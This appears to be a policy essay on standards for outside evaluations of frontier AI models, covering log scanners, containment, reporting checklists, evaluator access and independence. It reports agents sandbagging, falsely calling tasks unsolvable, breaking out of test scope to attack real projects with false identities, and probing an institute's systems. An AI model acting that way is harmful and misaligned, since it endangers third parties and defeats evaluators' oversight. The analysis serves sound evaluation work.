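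If a model does worse when it has a reason to, the evaluator should reject the low score as a measure of capability and use the higher one as a lower bound. She should not adjust the score for evaluation awareness, since nobody knows how much it changes the score. Instead, she should claim only that the results show how the model behaves when it may suspect a test. She should also report how often she saw signs of awareness and whether results differed between samples with and without them.

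Sometimes an auditor should decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Ivanov says in a forum post, citing the model's system card, that evaluation awareness was one reason. A standard should accept "inconclusive" as a verdict, because evaluators who must choose between pass and fail will tend to treat the absence of bad behaviour as a pass. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already moves in this direction. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the code asks developers to use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to add safety margins for the limits of their assessments.

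### Reading the logs

Evaluators find most of these problems in the logs. A single agent run can have thousands of steps, so evaluators need software to search the logs. Staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have written a guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The steps are to state the purpose, organise the logs, read some by hand, turn the general question into specific signs to look for, build a "scanner" that detects those signs, check the scanner against human labels, and use the results.

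The guide describes a case in which models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking puzzles. Researchers read some transcripts and found that a few models had declined to carry out important steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because models refuse in different ways. The researchers then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples. The language model scored 0.998 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, where 1 is perfect.

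This is an impressive result for a fairly easy task. After seeing it, the researchers noticed that some models gave up by claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the same labelled samples. That is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but evaluators who base a verdict on one should check its final version on transcripts that were not used to design it.

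Rare behaviour is much harder to count. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a scanner catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 90 real cases and 198 false ones, so people will have to read 288 transcripts to find the 90. The ten cases it missed are among the 9,712 runs it did not flag. If the evaluator reads 500 of those at random, she will probably find one missed case or none, and will still not know whether the scanner missed five or fifty.

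CAISI began with scanners that flagged too much and then narrowed them, which reduces the chance of overlooking a whole type of cheating. Its scanners became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task. It also combines the judgements of several models. An evaluator can also test a scanner on artificial examples of cheating, although real cheating may look different.

How much checking is enough depends on the claim. To show that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's database, an evaluator needs only one confirmed case. To show that it never does, or does so in fewer than one run in 1,000, she needs a good estimate of how many cases her scanner misses. Dubois and colleagues' open questions include how large a validation sample should be, how well scanners handle long transcripts, and how best to detect evaluation awareness. A standard can already require evaluators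 to keep complete logs, validate their scanners and publish the error rates, but it can't yet set a general pass mark for scanners.

### When the test reaches the outside world

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents of their own.

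AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from its test environment. It had done this, and switched off the developers' misuse filters, to find out the most the models could do. Such choices were common in frontier evaluations and fit OpenAI's advice to use the strongest credible setup for a capability claim. A standard that demanded strong elicitation but had no containment rules would therefore push careful evaluators towards the same conditions.

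AISI's account of the causes suggests several requirements that an auditor could check:

| What contributed to the incident | Possible requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access so that they could download tools | Allow only the connections the task needs, and justify any wider access in writing | Network settings and a dated approval |
| General security monitoring raised the alarm after the event | Watch runs live, with the power to block an action or stop the run | A successful trial of the alarm before testing |
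| Some faulty prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed | Solve each task by the intended route, in the exact setup the agent will have | A record of the solution |
| Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone | State the limits of the task in the prompt | The prompt itself |

AISI is introducing tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Live monitoring is needed because the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

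Checking that a task is solvable makes a test safer as well as more accurate. In an earlier AISI test that was accidentally impossible, a model was so persistent that it tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though in July some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

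Written limits are useful mainly because they make violations easier to identify. They can't replace technical barriers, since AISI has seen models break explicit rules in other tests. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

Containment can make a test less realistic. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an agent limited to a few approved sites may score lower than it would in their hands. An obviously artificial setting may also make the agent more likely to infer that it is being tested. As a compromise, CAISI runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. An evaluator could also put copies of useful public material inside the test environment. If she still has to leave something out, she should describe the result as the ability of an agent without open internet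 access.

AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that suspects a test may be more dangerous to outsiders, because it may treat a real person as part of the exercise. Evaluators can't rely on the agent to recognize real people, so the environment has to separate them from the test.

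Evaluators also need a plan for when containment fails. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, where most serious actions took place, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted other affected parties. It also plans an independent review by METR. A standard could require evaluators to stop similar tests, preserve the logs and notify anyone affected within a fixed time. The deadline should run from the discovery of the incident rather than the end of the investigation, because the people affected may need to remove code or warn their users long before anyone knows why the agent acted as it did. Evaluators should also keep the logs of uneventful tests. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

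## What should an evaluation report disclose?

Outsiders rarely see an evaluator's logs and usually get only a report, which may be a single paragraph in the developer's system card. Readers who want to repeat the test need the exact model version, prompts, settings, harness and scoring rules. Those deciding whether to believe the conclusion need to know the purpose of the test, what score would have changed the conclusion, and who paid the testers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a report may contain everything needed to rerun a test and still not help a reader understand what the score means.

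### Four lists of what to report

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with people who design, run and use evaluations. The checklist has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process (how the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest), and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For example, an auditor might assume that a model that fails at practice puzzles would also fail against a real network.

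The checklist covers little technical method and refers readers to other guides for it. The most detailed of those on reporting is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, one criterion covers how far a test can show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. The developer gets half a point for saying whether the score is strong evidence either way. To get the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would show the model has or lacks the ability, justify them, and say whether it chose them before the test. All the information has to be in one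 document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists six items that reports on AI agents should cover: the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. Canada's AI institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the AAIMES Network, an international group of government institutes. According to the post, evaluators should disclose at least their purpose, their method, the model's specifications, the caveats (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest.

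The table compares the four lists under the six Audit Cards headings, with method split into four rows. A dash means the list has no such item.

| What to report | Audit Cards | STREAM | OpenAI | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, credentials, background | Qualifications of the graders and of whoever wrote the answer key | – | – |
| Scope | Version, threats, intended uses, what would make the result obsolete | Threat, type of attacker, exact version, active safeguards | Type of claim, model, tools, safeguards | Purpose, context of use, version, settings |
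| Method: tasks and scoring | General set-up | Number and format of items, an example, grading, agreement between graders | Skills or failures that the tasks test | Metrics, datasets, instructions to human or AI graders |
| Method: effort | Prompting aids and tools | Prompts, tools, token and time limits, attempts to bypass safeguards | Harness, attempts, tokens, time, cost | Prompts and temperature |
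| Method: reading the score | What the scores mean and their limits | Confidence intervals, number of runs, human baseline, evidence that would have changed the verdict | – | Confidence intervals, whether the benchmark is saturated |
| Method: distorted results | – | Refusals | Cheating, leaked answers, refusals, sandbagging, evaluation awareness | Human checks on automatic scoring |
| Access and resources | Level of access, documents, staff, time, computing | Time to interpret results before release | – | – |
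| Integrity | Selection, pay, contract limits, conflicts of interest | Developer's role in creating the test | – | Relationship with the developer |
| Review | Reviewers, channel for corrections, who receives the results | Checks on the answer key, disagreements over the results | – | – |

No list would be enough by itself. OpenAI's is the only one with a proper item on cheating, but it has nothing on statistical uncertainty or on the evaluator's identity, pay and conflicts of interest, so an evaluator due a bonus for a favourable result could complete it without mentioning the bonus. The Audit Cards checklist could be completed without disclosing that the agent had looked up half the answers online.

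### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues also read 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders such as METR and the British and American institutes. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the six headings, and for its justifications, assumptions and limitations. They scored only the reporting, so a report could get 2 points for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

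The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven of the 20 included any information about the access, computing or time that the auditors had. Only three covered how the developer had chosen the evaluators, the terms of the contract or whether there were conflicts of interest, and these mostly described the people hired for human baselines rather than the auditors. None explained what would make its results obsolete. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so the company was evidently able to write fuller reports than some of these. One interviewee at an AI company attributed the gaps to lack of time, or to a belief that the technical details were enough evidence of quality.

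A three-point scale is crude, and the sample is now old, but readers clearly learned much more about the test than about the circumstances in which it was run.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to look more closely at the technical side of the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a description of the concrete evidence that would have overturned its conclusions.

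Individual tests scored lower than that combined figure. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. All three scorers had helped write STREAM and so had a stake in it, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and predate STREAM. Other developers' reports at the time were probably worse, and newer ones may be better.

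Reed and colleagues give two examples of what a reader can miss. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the rest. One comparison understates the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier version probably hid a real improvement. Because OpenAI had stated the answer format, outsiders could at least work out why the two results differed.

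Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, not only safety tests. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, they had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. These figures cover only what was entered in a database, so a setting that appeared only in a developer's PDF would probably count as missing.

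The same data show why the settings matter. Where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of that is chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error, but nobody can tell how much without knowing the settings.

### One sentence, rewritten

The sentence "External testers found no serious risk" is invented, but it only slightly exaggerates how little some system cards disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators and often omit their methods. A disclosure that covered the combined list might read as follows, also with invented details.

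> Tern Security, a firm of penetration testers, tested whether the model can break into a small company's network without expert help. Its four testers have 5 to 14 years' experience. The developer chose Tern from three bidders, paid a fixed fee and has no other business with it. The contract let the developer remove trade secrets from Tern's report but not change the findings. Tern tested version 3.1, the released version, with the misuse filters off. It had nine working days and could read the model's reasoning but not its training data. The developer then had a week to study the results before release. The agent tried 120 private tasks once each. In a typical task, it must find a password in a backup file and use it to log in to a second machine. A program checks whether the agent has copied a hidden code. A tester had already solved every task by the intended route. The agent could run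 commands and use 50 million tokens per task, at a cost of about $60. An annex contains the prompts, settings and harness. The agent solved 12 tasks, or 10% (95% interval for tasks of this kind: 6% to 17%). Eight junior penetration testers, recruited through a professional association, averaged 35% (25% to 45%). Before the test, Tern and the developer had agreed to treat an upper bound below 20% as evidence that the model lacks this ability. The agent refused two tasks; counting both as successes would raise the upper bound to 19%. The agent found one answer online, so Tern blocked the site and repeated the task, which the agent then failed. In nine runs the agent wrote that it might be in a test, but Tern saw no sign that it was holding back. With 5 million tokens per task the agent had solved six tasks, and its score was still rising at 50 million. The result depends on these tasks resembling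 real networks. It doesn't cover attackers who spend more or try repeatedly, and Tern tested no other risk. The result no longer applies if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, and Tern expects the next version to score higher. Two outside researchers reviewed this account, and one considered the 20% limit too high. Tern accepts corrections at the address in the annex.

This version takes about a page, and its conclusion is much weaker than the original sentence. The testers examined one risk for nine days, with a budget that a determined attacker could exceed. The result may still reassure readers, but they can see that the test falls far short of showing "no serious risk."

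### What evaluators may withhold

Publishing some details would do harm. The Canadian institute gives the example of question sets on weapons or cyberattacks, whose correct answers may be usable instructions. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would also give attackers a step-by-step guide.

Contamination is another reason to withhold test items. Withholding only a few doesn't prevent it, because developers can still train on similar material generated from the published ones. The Canadian institute concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially, and that they still disagree about how large. Withheld items also serve as a control. If a model does much better on the public items than on comparable private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data.

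Trade secrets are more contentious. McCaslin and colleagues don't want to force developers to reveal proprietary methods, and a good elicitation technique can be valuable to a competitor. The Canadian institute doesn't include commercial secrecy among its reasons for withholding information. OpenAI's exemption is the widest, because its whole list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and the company doesn't say what a report should offer instead. A developer could use that wording to leave out the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and the reader couldn't interpret the score without them.

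One good reason to keep such exemptions narrow is that readers can't tell whether a company withheld a detail for safety or out of embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Many of the facts missing from Staufer and colleagues' sample, such as how long the testers had or whether the developer paid them, could not help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test.

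Evaluators can often withhold the sensitive part of an item and disclose the rest. STREAM includes a model answer to a question about modifying a pathogen. It blacks out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but shows the structure of the task, the approximate length of the deleted passages and the question's difficulty relative to the others. Readers can still see that the test requires a detailed protocol rather than a textbook fact. For a dataset that is too dangerous to publish, the Canadian institute suggests explaining how it was built and validated, and perhaps adding made-up examples. Publishing one sample question carries little risk of contamination, so the developers of the three models in Reed and colleagues' study could probably have provided one.

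Fuller details can go into a private annex. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations; and the developer, which may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. An annex for trusted bodies could include the attack prompts and the hazardous questions. A court or regulator might demand the annex, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the contract should set out in advance how the evaluator would respond, for example by requiring it to warn the developer where the law allows and to ask for confidential treatment.

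A trusted party can also vouch for details that the public can't see. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for omitting sensitive details if it states that it gave them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them. The body should describe how it checked the details. For example, "We read the elicitation prompts, spent three days trying to improve on them and could not" is evidence that the score reflects the model's real ability, while "We received the elicitation prompts" confirms only that they were delivered. The body should also disclose its ties to the developer so that readers can judge its independence.

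Evaluators can also publish their own reports. SecureBio, which follows an expanded version of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, released one on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer. Readers can compare such a report with the system card to see what the developer left out. This works only if evaluators are free to publish, and according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disputes over publication already threaten their independence.

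### Should every report follow the same template?

A fixed template makes omissions visible. If every report has a line for the number of runs, readers will notice when it is blank, whereas in free prose they have to remember to look for it. Templates can also save time. Developers often write system cards in a hurry just before a release, with several teams contributing, and McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page form so that they don't have to work out what to include each time. They cite precedents in medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines prescribe how to report clinical trials, and in machine learning, where conferences have widely adopted reporting checklists. Staufer and colleagues also think official guidance should become more specific, for instance by including templates.

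The Canadian institute expects templates to spread but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. A team can learn to write the expected phrase in each box. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They acknowledge that a report can still satisfy STREAM while describing a very poor test. Specific questions also become outdated quickly and don't transfer well to other kinds of evaluation. STREAM covers benchmarks, and its criteria would need changes to suit red teaming or a trial with novices.

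Filling in templates also takes work, which burdens small evaluators most. Reuel and colleagues argue that people have rarely maintained documentation they must enter by hand, and that another form would duplicate what is already in system cards. Their software instead gathers details from existing records, shows readers what is missing and sets no pass mark. It presents the same record in technical terms for researchers and in plain language for officials, which addresses policy staff's complaint that they have no time to piece a result together. But the software can't extract details that nobody recorded, and in their database the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

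The objections are strongest against a template that prescribes how to run a test or fixes the length and form of every answer. They are much weaker against a short compulsory core, such as the rows of the table above, followed by as much free text as the evaluator needs. Every field in the core should have an answer, but the answer could be "not done" or "withheld", with a reason. STREAM already allows this for some criteria. For example, a developer that didn't check its automatic grader against human grading can get full credit by saying so and explaining why. With such a core, an evaluator with a new method could use the same form as everyone else, and an auditor could quickly check that no field is blank before the harder task of judging the reasons.

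## What access, time and independence does an outside evaluator need?

An evaluator can fill in every line of a reporting template and still have had too little time or access to evaluate the model well. If the developer gave her only four days and a chat window, reporting those limits doesn't remove them. Most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and they depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

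A shared standard could strengthen evaluators' bargaining position with developers. An evaluator who refuses bad terms alone may lose the work to a competitor, but if all evaluators refuse, the developer has to negotiate. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, could be that standard.

### What AEF-1 covers

NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1. One is SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities and helped write the standard. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to use it to describe the conditions of its work inside OpenAI. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the Forum, so evaluators are largely writing their own rules.

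SecureBio lists the standard's main provisions under five headings and explains how it meets each one. The last column suggests what an auditor could ask to see.

| Provision | SecureBio's practice | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the released one; asks for another without safety filters or safety training; states publicly if its access was insufficient | The request, the developer's answer and a list of the versions tested |
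| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results; gives no AI developer control over its work; discloses funding and other conflicts | Contracts, accounts and staff declarations |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports; lets the developer read them first and point out confidential business information | Drafts from before and after the developer's reading |
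| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, results and period of access, and how any shortage probably affected its judgement | The report and the logs |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property; does not let developers remove unfavourable findings; states whether the deletions affect its conclusions | The uncut report |

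SecureBio can meet several of these provisions by asking for what it needs and disclosing what it got. If a developer refuses to supply a version without safety training, SecureBio still follows its principles by reporting which versions it received. An organisation with little bargaining power can follow these rules because it doesn't need anyone's permission to disclose. But readers may not learn that a test was inadequate until the model is already on sale. A stricter standard would require the evaluator to decline the work or withhold a verdict unless a few listed conditions were met.

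SecureBio also has rules that go beyond AEF-1. It puts unique marker texts, called canary strings, into its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It forbids developers to train on the tests, doesn't give them the solutions to its private tasks, and reports only overall statistics so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. Developers therefore learn less about what their models got wrong, but this is a reasonable tradeoff because it lets SecureBio reuse its tests.

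### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for customers, and whether they can get past its safeguards | Abilities behind a refusal |
| Safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Why the model acted as it did |
| Reasoning traces (what the model writes while working out an answer) | Signs that it recognised the test, considered cheating or held back | Anything it didn't write down |
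| Weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities, what happens inside the model as it answers, and what a thief could do with a copy | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents, logs and training data | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, what agents did during internal use, and which test results the company left out | Anything nobody recorded |
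| Staff | Undocumented practices, disagreements, and which documents to ask for | Anything staff are afraid to mention |

A developer may use separate filters to block dangerous requests and also train the model to refuse them, so "safeguards off" may mean only that the filters are off. In that case, the model may still refuse to attack the practice network, and the evaluator won't know whether it could have succeeded. SecureBio therefore asks for a version with neither the filters nor the refusal training.

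The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim she is checking. To find out whether a paying customer can talk the model into an attack, she should use the same product as the customer. To check a claim that no agent has worked against the company during internal use, she needs the company's logs, because questioning the model can't replace them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research that found black-box access, meaning requests and answers alone, insufficient for many rigorous audits. A standard should therefore list the access that each type of claim requires. Brundage and colleagues do something similar with their AI Assurance Levels.

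Developers have good reason to be cautious, because every outsider with a copy of the weights is another possible target for thieves. One evaluator, METR, disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

One solution is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and equipment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests company-managed devices, time-limited sessions, activity logs and access only to what the task requires. It also warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records can undermine her independence. For example, if the developer's alignment team can see every search she makes, it can tell what she suspects and prepare an answer. The developer's security staff could keep the activity logs to themselves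 unless they suspect a leak, and a neutral party could hold the evaluator's notes.

Researchers who test models without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes calls for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies won't punish such research. A safe harbour would mainly help people who use the public interface. They still wouldn't get the logs, but they could check a company's claims without first agreeing to its terms.

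### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little time an evaluator may get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the public release, but according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days (six calendar days).

NPR reported the disclosure but not which tests SecureBio dropped. Readers need to know, because dropping one of three tests of textbook knowledge matters much less than dropping the only test of whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's published practice is to list the tests it ran. A standard should also require evaluators to list the tests they planned but cut, and explain why they cut each one.

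Lack of time mainly affects the work people have to do. Suppose four evaluators test an agent on 120 tasks. Computers can run the tasks side by side overnight, but at half an hour per transcript, the evaluators need 60 hours to read the results. In four eight-hour days they have 128 working hours, so reading would take almost half their time and leave the rest for preparation, elicitation, repeat runs and the report. In 20 days they have 640 hours, and reading takes less than a tenth. Evaluators short of time will be tempted to skip the transcripts and so miss cheating and broken tasks.

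Other evaluators report similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects the shortage to get worse.

A fixed minimum of 20 days would be simple to check, but the time needed varies by test. An evaluator who reruns an existing benchmark on a slightly changed model may need two days, while a trial with novices can take months. Developers can also fairly object that 16 more business days would delay a release by over three weeks. They could avoid most of that delay by giving evaluators an earlier version to prepare on, then a few days with the final version to confirm the main results. Evaluators would still have to repeat any test that the changes between versions might affect.

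A standard could make 20 business days the default and require a written reason for any shorter period. The period should start when the evaluator's access works, and restart if the developer replaces the model with a substantially different one. Evaluators also need renewed access after the release. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks.

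### The developers' report and the evaluators' letter

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies, which develop AI, assess their models. A company's internal team first assesses what a model can do, then whether the safeguards work. Outsiders can help at either stage by confirming the company's results, adding methods independent of the company's own, or supplying expertise it lacks.

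The Forum recommends these assessments only "where appropriate", and internal teams remain in charge of both stages. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised this type of arrangement in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She argued that results can be biased when companies write and grade their own tests.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents. The Forum's page lists more than 100 signatories, while Jefferson Public Radio, apparently describing the same letter, reports more than 200 researchers and evaluators. The signatories want all frontier companies to embed evaluators to examine their models, their training, deployment and oversight practices, and serious incidents. They say each company should admit several organisations with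 different expertise and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of its employees. They also want the evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms on which they work.

Both groups think outsiders add expertise and a useful check, but they disagree about who decides when a check is needed. A company that follows the developers' report can decide that outside assessment is inappropriate for a particular model, and an auditor couldn't show that it had broken any rule. The signatories' demands would give companies less discretion. But they include giving evaluators the same access as a company's own safety staff, which is hard to apply because access varies among those staff. Someone who tests biological risks, for example, may have no reason to read the security team's reports. A standard would have to name the systems and records that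 evaluators can access.

Both texts also reflect their writers' interests. The developers keep their discretion, and many of the letter's signatories would get more work and influence if companies accepted their demands. The demand for several evaluators is still valuable, because a company would find it harder to justify dropping one critic out of four than dropping its only one.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

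OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outsiders "employee-level" access, and in November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will check OpenAI's claims about covert subversion by its models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training and publish findings, but its work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to an audit.

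Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning traces, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents that argue why a model is safe.
- They can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
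- OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request that it remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
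- The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and can hear complaints.

The publication rule is the most serious restriction. A model can do harm before its release, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did when they attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the board committee will learn about it but the public won't. OpenAI has good reasons not to have an unreleased product described in detail, but it could let Transluce publish one sentence saying that it found a serious problem in an internal model.

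Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but concludes on his blog thezvi that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is right on the published terms. The pilot still gives outsiders material they rarely see, and Transluce's promise to publish refused requests will let readers judge how well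 the pilot works. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR and Redwood Research examined internal records.

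Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

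OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denies that it has dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

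Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is correct, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. But METR is among the four assessors that OpenAI named in November, so the company has not cut ties.

Both accounts point to the same gap in the rules. If the three broke a policy, it wasn't clear enough to stop experienced staff, one of whom dealt with METR as part of his job. If they didn't, the company could dismiss people for cooperating with an investigation by calling it a leak. A written agreement between developer and evaluator could list what named employees may disclose and through which channel, and forbid punishing them for those disclosures. It could also require the developer to give a written reason whenever it removes an evaluator's contact, and let the evaluator report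 the removal.

OpenAI's list of approved employees partly solves this problem, because employees on it know they may talk to evaluators. But it also lets the company choose whom evaluators interview. Evaluators should be able to add names to the list and hold some interviews without a manager present.

### Conflicts of interest at Accenture and METR

In mid-September, Anthropic announced the field's first embedded partnership, which is to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of employees. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. When NPR asked about the two roles, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred NPR to the companies' press releases, which don't mention the potential conflict of interest.

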